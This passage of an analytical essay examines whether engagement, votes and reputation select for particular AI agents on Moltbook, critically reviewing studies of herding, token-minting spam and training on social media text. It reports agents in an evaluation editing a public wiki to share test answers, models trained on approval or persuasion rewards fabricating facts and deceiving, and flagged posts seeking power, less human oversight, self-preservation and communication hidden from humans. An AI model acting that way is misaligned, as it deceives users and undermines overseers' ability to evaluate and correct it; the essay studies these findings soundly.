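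This finding is partly circular, because karma is a total of past approval. An agent that writes popular posts will have high karma and will also receive engagement on its next post, even if no other agent looks at its karma. The figures from De Marzo, Marin and Garcia have the same ambiguity. An author's karma, followers and other measures of standing explained a quarter of the variation in upvotes, while the size of the discussion explained a sixth.

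Another possible explanation is cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely, whether or not the early success was deserved. Suppose two agents, Lark and Plover, write equally good posts and start with one vote each. Each new vote goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. After two more votes, there is a two-in-three chance that one agent leads by three votes to one. If Lark is ahead, it will get 75 of the next 100 votes on average, for a total of 78 against Plover's 26. Its lead would grow from two votes to 52, although its posts are no better. If the two agents started again, Plover might pull ahead instead.

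This process alone does not select any trait. Lark's lead came from luck and belongs to Lark's account, so if someone clones Lark's folder and registers the clone, the new account starts with no karma. If people copy whichever agents are famous, cumulative advantage increases drift, because most copies descend from a few lucky accounts. It could also strengthen selection if a trait gives agents a slight edge in their first few votes and that edge then grows.

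Moltbook's early data fit cumulative advantage but do not establish it. Price and colleagues divided agents into four groups by when they first posted during the site's first 12 days. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent, and the latest averaged 1.9. They point out that late arrivals had less time to collect votes, and that the first agents may have had more skilled owners, promotion from the site or less competition. The vote counts are also suspect. One post in their data had 886,840 upvotes, while the highest count in Zerhoudi and colleagues' much larger dataset was 7,858. The medians, 21 for the earliest group and 1 for the latest, are less sensitive to extreme counts.

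If advantage accumulated strongly, the same agents should stay on top. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, a study led from the University of Maryland, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) mapped who commented on whom each day. They ranked agents with PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents that receive a lot of attention themselves. The leading agents' share of influence fell sharply after the first few days, and different agents led on different days. This counts against lasting advantage in comments, although the data end in mid-February and do not cover votes.

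An individual post has little time to build up an advantage. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the average post received 99.4% of its three-day upvotes within 24 hours. Among posts that received comments, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 52% got the first one within a minute, before many votes could have affected their position in the feed. Any lasting advantage would therefore have to carry over from one post to the next, perhaps through followers. Estimates of the correlation between karma and followers conflict. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports 0.43, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report 0.001. A few extreme accounts may explain the lower figure, since the five agents with the most karma together held 551,000 points but averaged only ten posts each.

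### Experiments with random head starts

Experiments can separate the effect of popularity from whatever made something popular. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol choose which of 114 economics papers to read from their titles and abstracts. In 20 groups of ten agents, some papers began with five selections that no agent had made. Later agents chose these papers 60.00% of the time, compared with 14.45% for papers without the head start. Since Chupilkin assigned the head starts at random, differences between the papers cannot explain the gap.

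The agents' own preferences still shaped their choices when counts were visible. In a separate experiment with 1,000 agents, Chupilkin compared groups that could see earlier choices with groups that could not. The overall rankings of the papers were very similar, with a correlation of 0.953. Seeing earlier choices mainly concentrated selections on fewer papers, with an average of 13.2 papers receiving 80% of the selections, compared with 22.6 in the groups that could not see them.

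A larger experiment found stronger effects of early luck. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents on 13 models choose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group saw no information about earlier choices, to measure how appealing each song was on its own. Sixteen other groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received in their own group, and half of these groups saw the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

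When songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's independent appeal did. This was true for all 13 models. In a similar experiment with people, popularity moved closer to independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. Hashemi and colleagues found no reliable correction of this kind among the AI agents. Models with higher scores on a general capability index were less easily swayed, so the effect may be smaller among agents running on newer models.

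Position in the feed may matter more than the number of votes. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) simulated a feed modeled on Moltbook's and varied the number of likes separately from the order of items. Visible likes could not make up for a poor position. Votes do not change the order in which agents see posts if they read the newest first, as those in the field experiment did.

These experiments show that engagement can bring more engagement. But the agents were choosing songs, papers and news items, and none of the experiments measured whether popular agents stayed active longer.

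### Whether agents post more after a success

*MoltNet* comes closest to testing whether popularity keeps agents active. For each of about 45,000 agents with positive karma, it found the agent's highest-scoring post (upvotes minus downvotes) and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. A share above one half means that the agent posted more after its best-received post than before it. The average share fell with karma, from about 60% among the agents with the most to about 35% among those with around 5. *MoltNet* interprets this as evidence that agents, especially popular ones, respond to social reward.

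The calculation would produce much of this pattern even if votes had no effect. Suppose an agent's best-received post is equally likely to be any of its n posts. The average share of its posts that come after the best one is then (n − 1)/(2n), because the best post counts in the total but not among the posts after it. This share is 33% for agents with three posts, 45% for agents with ten and 49% for agents with 50. Agents with more karma have probably posted more, so their share should be higher.

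Only the shares above one half need another explanation, and reverse causation could provide it. An agent that keeps posting after its best post has more chances to collect karma, so ranking agents by karma puts the most persistent ones at the top. Timing could also contribute, because an agent might receive its highest score in the first days, when there was less competition, and then join the rush to mint tokens. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 minting commands. Each would count as a post after the agent's success, even if that success had not prompted it.

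A better test would take similar posts that received different numbers of votes by chance and compare how often the agents posted afterwards. Even if agents posted more after receiving more votes, that would not show that owners keep popular agents running longer. An agent could post 50 times in February and be switched off in March, while another posts five times and is still running in June.

### Whether rewarded agents change what they write

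*MoltNet* also reports that agents move away from their stated personas after their best-received posts. It used a language model to convert each profile description and post into numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar each agent's posts were to its profile. Among 9,214 agents with a substantial profile and at least three posts, average similarity fell from 0.345 before the best-received post to 0.256 after it. Similarity fell for 71.0% of these agents.

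But similarity falls over time anyway. In *MoltNet*'s data, among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity of everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. This decline is smaller, but a running average includes the early material and so understates how much the newest posts have changed. Splitting an agent's history at almost any point would probably show a decline. *MoltNet* does not report the relevant comparison, which is a split at a randomly chosen post.

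Changes in the type of post could produce the same result. A new agent may first introduce itself in words similar to its profile, then later publish minting commands that don't resemble any agent's profile. If its introduction or another early post happened to get the most votes, the agent would seem to have abandoned its persona because of the reward.

The Maryland study has a better control. Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten. In each group, they identified the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. They then measured whether the agent's next group of posts was closer in meaning to the successful posts and further from the unsuccessful ones. An agent that adapted to feedback would write more about programming tools if its posts about them got votes and its poems did not.

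They repeated the calculation after randomly shuffling the scores within each group. This breaks any connection between votes and content but preserves the agent's ordinary changes over time. The results with real and shuffled scores were almost identical, and both centered on zero. They also found no adaptation in a similar test of wording.

The test may be weak, because votes on Moltbook contain little information. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so the best and worst posts in many groups of ten would have few real differences. The test also leaves out agents with too few posts to form two groups. Still, anyone who claims that votes make agents change their content needs to show a larger effect than shuffled scores produce. Li and colleagues did not test whether votes make agents post more often, so their result does not contradict that part of *MoltNet*'s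 interpretation.

Even if agents clearly changed their behaviour in response to votes, that would be learning, or a reaction to what the model had just read, rather than selection among agents. It would matter for selection only if the new habit were saved in files that clones inherit and agents with the habit then left more copies than agents without it.

Selection could act on types of post even if the number of agents stayed the same. If votes led an agent to repeat a successful format, that format would become more common at the expense of others. The Maryland result is evidence against this too, since agents did not move toward the content or wording of their successful posts.

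### Whether attention leads to copies

The claim that attention leads to more copies of an agent has the least evidence. None of the Moltbook studies above recorded whether people copied the files of popular agents more often than those of unpopular ones. The closest evidence is about copied text and comes from a public wiki. In June 2026, AI agents taking timed tests in OpenAI's evaluation system discovered that they could edit the wiki and used it to share answers. The public record includes what each agent wrote and what that agent could have seen beforehand.

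De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used this record to separate the effect of visibility from that of past success. Among pages that a similar number of agents had already used, a page with ten lines in the list of recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as a page with one line. Among pages with similar visibility, having more than a few previous users made almost no further difference, so a page's past popularity counted for little once it had dropped out of view.

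The names that agents chose for themselves followed a similar pattern. If 20% of the last 30 names included the word "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the popularity of different name parts with a simulation in which newcomers copied recent names at random and occasionally invented new ones. No name part in the simulation had any advantage, but a few still became very common. Random copying could also have produced the lopsided popularity that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found on Moltbook.

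A laboratory task also suggests that agents often copy without much regard to success. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied others more often than human participants did. The correlation between copying and earnings was 0.25 for the agents, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two conventional search algorithms.

These studies make it plausible that attention leads to copies of posts, names and phrases. Copying an agent is harder, because a reader cannot clone its folder unless the owner shares it. If engagement only leads owners to keep their agents running, agents that get more of it may last longer without being copied, which is sorting.

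To test the whole chain, researchers could, with permission from Moltbook and the agents' owners, give a few early upvotes to a random half of a group of new agents. They would then record each agent's later engagement, how long it stayed active and how many people copied its files. If people would normally copy 10% of such agents within three months, and the extra votes raised this to 15%, the researchers would need about 680 agents in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 new agents a day, roughly the rate in October, recruiting them would take about 45 days if every owner agreed.

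The extra votes would show whether engagement causes copying, but not which traits it favors. To learn that, the researchers would also have to assign personalities at random, as in the field experiment, but with many agents per personality.

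## Testing whether engagement rewards low-quality output

Selection by engagement could improve a platform if agents upvoted the most accurate and useful posts, but would make it worse if they upvoted the worst ones. To find out which happens, researchers need a measure of quality that does not depend on votes. If they define a good post as one with many upvotes, quality will match engagement no matter what the posts contain.

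### Measures of quality

Accuracy is the clearest measure of quality when there is an answer key, as in the simulated market where accuracy collapsed once tokens had a price. Few forum posts have an answer key, so researchers use other measures. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) counted a social media post as disinformation if it included a figure that was missing from the news article it was based on. This rule wrongly flags true figures from other sources and misses false claims that contain no numbers.

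Relevance is how much a comment responds to the post above it. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured it by word overlap, which is the number of different words that the comment and the post share divided by the number in the two combined. They give the average as 3.2% in one place and 0.69% in another. Overlap is always low when a short comment answers a long post, even if the comment is relevant. A comment with 20 different words, all of which appear in a post with 300 different words, has an overlap of only 6.7%.

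Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a program trained on debates to classify how comments relate to posts, and it found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases. But a comment that asks a question or offers thanks can be relevant without arguing for or against anything. Ayan scored how similar posts and their comments were in meaning, then compared them with random pairs. Among conversational posts, the real pairs averaged 0.182 and the random pairs 0.117, so agents were responding to what the posts were about, if only loosely.

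Duplication is easy to count but hard to interpret. In *MoltNet*'s data, 30.4% of post titles appeared at least three times, but some of these belonged to commands that work only if an agent copies them exactly. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) divided the number of different words in early Moltbook posts by the total number of words and got 0.007. They consider this very low even for 23.2 million words. However, the ratio falls as any collection grows, and they did not calculate it for an equally large collection of human posts. Low duplication does not guarantee quality either, since an original post can be wrong.

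Researchers usually measure harm by asking a language model to judge each post, and the model's errors matter most when harmful posts are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts are harmful, and the model catches all of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 30 posts, two-thirds of them harmless. Keyword searches flag fewer harmless posts but miss more harmful ones. Ayan found racial or homophobic slurs in only 105 of 815,735 conversational posts, but a search for slurs would miss politely worded scams.

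### Training models on audience approval

El and Zou ran the best-known experiment on whether approval favors bad output. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

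For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, reasoning before each one. Twenty readers then gave their thoughts on the messages and chose one. GPT-4o mini simulated all the readers, using a different short biography for each.

In the simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou kept the message that most readers preferred, along with its reasoning, and discarded the other. They then trained the model to make the preferred text more likely by minimizing the average of −log π(m | a), where π(m | a) is the probability that the model writes the preferred message m given the source a. Their second method, text feedback, did the same but also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 readers thought.

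Each trained model then competed against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate against original | Share with false or unsupported content, before → after | Share with other problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
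| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% | |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% | |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | New figures: 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist language: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | New figures: 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist language: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | New figures: 1.7% → 4.8% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | New figures: 7.8% → 5.5% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

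Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The exception was Llama's social media posts, in which new figures became less common.

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because two of its three pairs of figures combine results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, from Llama after text feedback. The election figures, a 4.9% gain in votes and 22.3% more disinformation, come from different models. When Llama gained 4.9 points, its disinformation rose by 26.2%. The social media figures do come from one model trained one way. Qwen gained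 7.5 points in engagement and produced 188.6% more disinformation.

These percentages also make small changes look large. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of the checks it flagged 2.54% of the pitches both before and after training. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is much clearer, at about three more posts in a hundred.

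Deception can explain little of the gain in sales. Even if each of Llama's additional misleading pitches had turned a loss into a win, they would have added only 0.3 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9. For Qwen's social media posts, deception can account for at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many cases, the readers mostly preferred something else about the trained models' writing, and the invented details were a by-product.

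El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. Participants preferred the later version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be, because the choices came from only 38 people comparing 49 pairs of pitches. El and Zou also did not test whether people preferred the misleading pitches.

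The amount of deception that results from training models to win approval depends on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the training with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and location, win rates rose again, but the harms were mixed. Averaged over models and methods, misrepresentation increased by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, while election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

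### A stronger reward for persuasion

A later experiment found a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One model acted as the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify.

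Wei and colleagues rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how much it raised the juror's estimate of the chance of conviction. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps against a juror whose estimate started at 10%. By the end, each model raised the estimate by 86 percentage points on average, up from 49 for the smaller model and 37 for the larger. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. Both models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which their training had not included.

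Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 trials to see which tactics were associated with success, adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Among the most closely associated were false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change its belief, along with some honest tactics such as logical argument. The reward did not favor lying over honest argument, but it did not discourage lying either.

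Some of the fabrications were probably mistakes. Later versions of the models were worse at recognizing false claims as false, even when Wei and colleagues asked about the claims outside the trial. Teaching a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable tactics with a penalty for unacceptable ones gave the best compromise between persuasion and honesty.

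### Selection by a trainer

Both experiments involve selection, but not among live agents. In El and Zou's, the competitors were two messages written by the same model. The trainers kept one, discarded the other and changed the model's weights to make messages like the one they kept more likely. No agent lost customers, shut down or left copies of itself. Training was a single pass through the data, so changes could not build up over many generations.

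For the same process to happen on a live platform, someone would have to do what the trainers did. Owners could compare their agents' sales and copy the instruction files of the best sellers, or a developer could train a new model on posts that received many votes. Moltbook does neither automatically. A live audience may also be harder to fool than a simulated one. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and can penalize made-up claims. A customer who receives the wrong watch case can also return it.

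The experiments therefore show what approval would favor if it controlled copying. Whether votes on Moltbook favor the same things is a separate question.

### Votes and content on Moltbook

If votes reward bad output, posts with lower independent quality scores will get more votes. If votes merely fail to filter it out, quality scores and votes will be unrelated. Quality could still decline in the second case, because bad posts are often quicker to produce and votes don't select against them.

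The correlation of 0.063 between word count and upvotes, mentioned earlier, means that length accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found an even weaker correlation, 0.018, between including a link and upvotes. But a long post may be padded and a link may lead to spam, so these figures do not show that votes are unrelated to quality.

Longer posts get more comments, probably in part because many of the shortest posts are token-minting commands. Ayan found that 61.3% of conversational posts received a comment, compared with 8.2% of token commands. At least in this comparison, the less repetitive posts got more engagement.

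Comment counts can also reward repetition. In Ayan's data, 0.16% of posts had 52.8% of all comments, mostly short, formulaic replies from a few bots. A researcher who measured success by comments would rank these threads highest. Upvotes rise more slowly than comments, and De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that this held after accounting for contentious content, so arguments that attract replies without approval don't fully explain the gap.

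The best evidence that votes do not filter out low-quality output is how rare downvotes are. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on Moltbook posts, so downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes. On Reddit, they typically make up 10 to 20%. Moltbook's comments received even less scrutiny. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% had no upvotes, and all of them together received 1,084 downvotes.

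The agents' voting may reflect their instructions more than their preferences. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made upvoting a step in its checklist. The checklist in Wilson and colleagues' field experiment also had a step for upvoting whatever the agents "genuinely find interesting", but none for downvoting.

The data so far are more consistent with voters failing to filter out bad posts than with voters preferring them, but researchers could test this directly. They could take a random sample of conversational posts, hide the authors' names and votes, and have people rate the posts for accuracy and usefulness. With about 800 posts, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between ratings and votes. If noise in the ratings lowered their correlation with true quality to 0.7, researchers would need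 about 1,600 posts. They should also compare posts by the same author, since well-known agents get more votes whatever they write.

### The token-minting wave

Engagement did little to spread the most common low-quality output on Moltbook, minting commands in a format called MBC-20. These commands made up 57.2% of posts in *MoltNet*'s data, and about 60% of them (356,389) appeared on a single day, 9 February.

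Developers outside Moltbook created MBC-20 by adapting a similar system for Bitcoin. According to Ayan, someone creates a token by publishing a command that gives its name and maximum supply. Other agents then claim some by posting a short "mint" command, usually for a fixed amount such as 100. A separate website reads Moltbook's posts and credits the tokens to the agents. Agents that have linked a cryptocurrency wallet can claim them as tokens on a public blockchain.

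The payment therefore depended on publishing the command, and a post with no votes earned as much as a popular one. The prospect of tokens is a much better explanation than engagement for why so many agents published nothing but token commands, because more than nine in ten of these posts received no comments.

*MoltNet* found 886 posts about MBC-20 in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of MBC-20 commands. So some agents could recognize and criticize low-quality posts, but few of them downvoted those posts.

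Falling rewards may also explain why the wave subsided, as Ayan suggests. Minting would stop paying once a token reached its maximum supply or lost its value. Researchers could check this by comparing each token's daily number of commands with its remaining supply and price. If minting stopped when a token's supply ran out, while votes on the commands stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that tokens drove the wave.

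Minting could still be a case of selection. If owners saw others collecting tokens and copied the setup, the minting instructions spread because minting earned tokens. But the reward came from outside Moltbook, so a researcher who recorded only votes and comments would miss it.

### Power-seeking posts among the most upvoted

Posts about gaining power could do more harm than spam if votes favored them. For *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, the AI safety group PropensityLabs used Google's Gemini to examine the 1,000 most upvoted posts from Moltbook's early days. Gemini flagged 93 as attempts or proposals to gain influence on the site in ways its designers had not intended. Of these, 55 proposed changing the site's rules or structure to give agents more authority. Another 16 sought resources such as moderator privileges, 8 sought less human oversight, 7 were about self-preservation,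 and 7 were about hiding communication from humans.

PropensityLabs concluded that power seeking makes agents popular, but the study did not examine ordinary posts, so it has no base rate. If Gemini would flag 2% of all posts, flagged posts are more than four times as common among the most upvoted as they are overall, but if it would flag 15%, they are less common among the most upvoted. Also, if Gemini wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, about half of the 93 posts it flagged are errors.

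According to PropensityLabs, the 65 agents that wrote the flagged posts made up 0.52% of all agents but had received 64% of all upvotes. This comparison is circular, because these agents were chosen from those that already had a post in the top 1,000. Any 65 agents from that group would have far more upvotes than the average agent.

Within the top 1,000, flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as the others. But a single account, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts, and votes from Moltbook's first days are unreliable for the reasons given earlier. PropensityLabs also tested whether agents that had seen such posts went on to write similar ones and found no sign of it.

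People, rather than agents, may have written many of the posts. *humans can post on moltbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a person can send text directly to the site's server without setting up an agent. PropensityLabs' follow-up, *Humans on Moltbook*, estimated who had written each post. A language model's judgment of the style counted for 70% of the estimate, and statistics such as variation in sentence length for 30%. By this measure, people probably wrote two-thirds of the top 1,000 posts and 54 of the 93 flagged ones.

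PropensityLabs emphasizes that AI authors were 1.43 times as likely as people to write a flagged post. Judging by the counts, Gemini flagged 39 of about 333 AI posts (11.7%) and 54 of about 667 human posts (8.1%). This difference could easily be due to chance. It may also come from one account, Senator_Tommy, which PropensityLabs considers probably an AI. If all of that account's roughly 21 flagged posts were counted as AI posts, removing them would lower the AI rate to about 6%, below the rate for people.

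The method for identifying who wrote each post is also uncertain, because a person can post text that a chatbot wrote, and an owner can instruct an agent to play a power-hungry senator. PropensityLabs acknowledges both problems. Its count shows that some posts about gaining power were popular early on, but it doesn't show that votes favored such posts or that agents wrote most of them.

### Feedback through training data

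Low-quality posts could also affect agents that never read Moltbook, if developers train new models on text from the site. Brach and colleagues argue that this is plausible because developers collect large amounts of text from the web, often without checking whether people or machines wrote it. They add that Moltbook posts frequently link to other Moltbook pages, which could lead web crawlers to more of the same material.

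Researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days, using three levels of training, then tested it on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Its score fell from 36.6% to 23.1% with the lightest training and 18.7% with the heaviest. Training on the same number of Reddit posts lowered the score to about 21% at every level. Ratings of the model's behavior also fell with both kinds of data, with no consistent difference between them.

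Brach and colleagues conclude that Moltbook text is about as risky as other unfiltered social media text. Without the Reddit comparison, the fall to 18.7% would have looked like evidence that AI-written posts are especially dangerous. The experiment cannot show whether social media text is itself the problem, because it did not include a third kind of text, such as encyclopedia articles.

They also trained on posts regardless of votes, so their result does not show what engagement contributes. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, came closer to testing this with human posts from Twitter. They trained four models on either short, highly popular tweets or long tweets with no likes, replies or shares. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions was 57.2% after training on the short, popular tweets and 72.1% after the long, unpopular ones. The gap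 was smaller when they instead divided tweets by quality, as judged by GPT-4o mini, with accuracy at 67.7% after the low-quality tweets and 76.6% after the high-quality ones.

In the main comparison, the popular tweets were under 30 tokens and the unpopular ones over 100, so the results could reflect either popularity or length. But Xing and colleagues report that popularity was a better indicator of the overall damage than length. Developers who favor popular posts when choosing training data could therefore make their models worse. Repeating the experiment with Moltbook posts of equal length would show whether selecting posts by agents' votes has the same effect.

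How the posts describe AI could also matter. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behavior. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Moltbook has many posts by agents about their own nature and their relations with humans, so training on it could influence models in ways that a test of common misconceptions would not detect.

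The small amount of text limits this influence. The posts that Brach and colleagues collected contain 23.2 million words, which would be two or three parts in 100,000 of a training set of a trillion tokens. Including comments would make the share several times larger, but it would still be tiny unless developers gave the material extra weight. Tice and colleagues deliberately increased the share of text about AI, so their results do not show what such a small amount would do.

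## Testing whether reputation does the selecting

A vote on Moltbook responds to a single post, while a reputation is a record of an agent's past conduct that others use to decide how to treat it. Reputation could therefore favor agents that behave well even if nobody upvotes their posts. Suppose an agent sells translations, and its SOUL.md includes an instruction to point out phrases it is unsure of. If customers can look up its earlier jobs, they may choose it again. It then earns more, and its owner has a reason to keep it running or clone it. A clone would inherit the instruction but not the record, which belongs to an account or a payment address, so each clone would have to build a new reputation.

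Honesty can spread through reputation only if an agent's record reflects how it behaved, others consult that record, and the agents they favor leave more copies.

### When a good record pays

In indirect reciprocity, individuals help those who have helped others. Biologists often study it with the donation game, as in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*. A player who helps loses c, and the other player gains a larger benefit b. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if both refuse.

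Records can change this. Suppose most agents are helpers, which help every partner except those they know to have refused help before, and let q be the chance that an agent knows its partner's record. Under the payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, two helpers who meet earn b − c each. An agent that never helps earns b from a helper that doesn't know its record and nothing from one that does, for an average of (1 − q)b. Helping pays better if

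b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for q is one third, and helpers earn 2 per encounter. Agents that never help earn 2.4 if q is 0.2, so they would spread, but only 1.5 if q is 0.5, so they would decline.

This calculation assumes that helpers are already common. Reputation can protect honesty more easily than it can establish it, because a lone helper among agents that never help gets nothing back and loses c whenever it doesn't know a partner's record. With the same payoffs and q at 0.5, helpers do better only once they make up more than half the population. When q is 0.8, the threshold falls to one eighth.

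The records also have to be fair. A rating system that counts every refusal to help as misconduct would punish an agent for turning away a known cheat. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* therefore divides a social norm into a rule for how to act and a rule for how to judge. Judging is harder in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, where observers know the recipient's record only some of the time and cannot tell a justified refusal from a selfish one without it.

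### How opinions spread

The value of q depends partly on how far agents pass on what they have seen. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varied this distance in two simulated games. Its agents were reinforcement learners, neural networks that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, rather than language models like those on Moltbook.

In a group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 15 agents sat at random tables of five, and each chose whether to cooperate with its table or betray it. An agent formed a good opinion of tablemates that cooperated, and a bad one of any that betrayed it while it was cooperating. It then averaged its opinions with those of all agents within a set broadcast radius. The agents learned to betray when there were no reputations, but with reputations they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether the radius was 5, 10 or unlimited.

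Wu and Silva suggest that the radius made little difference because the tables changed every round, so agents soon had first-hand knowledge of most others. The reward rule may also explain the small effect. Each agent received its payoff from the game plus its own reputation, which was the average of the whole population's opinions, from −1 to 1, whatever the radius. At a table of cooperators, a steady cooperator earned 2 + 1 = 3 and a steady betrayer earned 3 − 1 = 2. Cooperators therefore earned more even if no agent treated betrayers differently, whereas in indirect reciprocity betrayers are penalized through how others respond to them.

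The radius mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples that regrow only where some remain. Agents can also use a beam to temporarily remove one another from play. With reputations, they collected more than 110 apples each on average, compared with about 50 without. A wider radius led to larger and more sustainable harvests, but with an unlimited radius, agents shared the apples less equally, perhaps because everyone could recognize and repeatedly punish those with bad reputations. Wu and Silva also assumed that agents always report their opinions truthfully.

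*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports donation games between language-model agents instructed to maximize their own long-term gains. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public comment on the donor in one of five graded tones. Without this gossip, agents on GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and those on DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat never did. Gossip consistently increased cooperation, and agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. They could also discount false gossip by comparing it with their own experience.

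Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation in an endless game if agents value the next round at least c/b times as much as the current one. With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is again one third, but it now applies to patience rather than knowledge. If agents know which round is the last, refusing to help is the only stable outcome. Models trained for reasoning followed these incentives more closely than ordinary chat models, which sometimes helped when it wasn't in their interest.

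Neither experiment copied or removed agents. In Wu and Silva's games, the cooperation came from training, while in Zhu and colleagues' games it came from agents reading the gossip. The experiments support the idea that reputation can change how agents behave, but they did not test whether it changes which agents multiply.

### Cheap new identities

A bad record deters cheating only if it stays with the agent that earned it. Suppose an agent that never helps can open a new account before each encounter at cost k, and helpers trust newcomers. Helpers never see its record, so it earns b − k while honest agents earn b − c. Cheating therefore earns more than honesty whenever a new account costs less than helping. With b = 3, c = 1 and accounts that cost 0.01, the cheater earns 2.99 per encounter and an honest agent earns 2.

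One defense is to distrust newcomers, so that an account earns little until it has built up a record. But this also limits honest newcomers, including clones. If an honest agent leaves ten copies, all ten earn little until each has built up its own record.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds on earlier work on easily replaced pseudonyms, including a 2001 paper by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick. But in its model, the possible gain from fraud grows with an agent's reputation, because customers entrust more business to an agent with a good record. The agent weighs what it could take now against the profit it would lose by ruining its record and starting again.

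For example, suppose an agent earns $20 a month and could steal $400 from its customers. If it could rebuild its business under a new name in ten months, it would lose about $200 in profit, so it would still gain by cheating. If rebuilding took 30 months, it would lose about $600, and honesty would be more profitable. Gatta and colleagues also consider a stake, a deposit the agent forfeits if it cheats. A $250 stake would make honesty more profitable even with the ten-month rebuild, but it would also tie up the money of agents that never intended to cheat. Gatta and colleagues did not test their theoretical model on working agents.

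Cheap identities also make it easy to fake good reviews with Sybil accounts, which lowers the value of everyone's records.

### Karma as a record of conduct

Karma is the closest thing Moltbook has to a public reputation. Zerhoudi and colleagues, at the University of Passau, found that karma was almost unrelated to how much an agent posted and commented, with a correlation of 0.050. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts. Even if all four had matched the most upvoted post in the data, they would have earned it only about 31,000. The rest must have come from elsewhere, such as comments, deleted posts or errors in the site's early vote counts. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts did not earn their karma by taking part.

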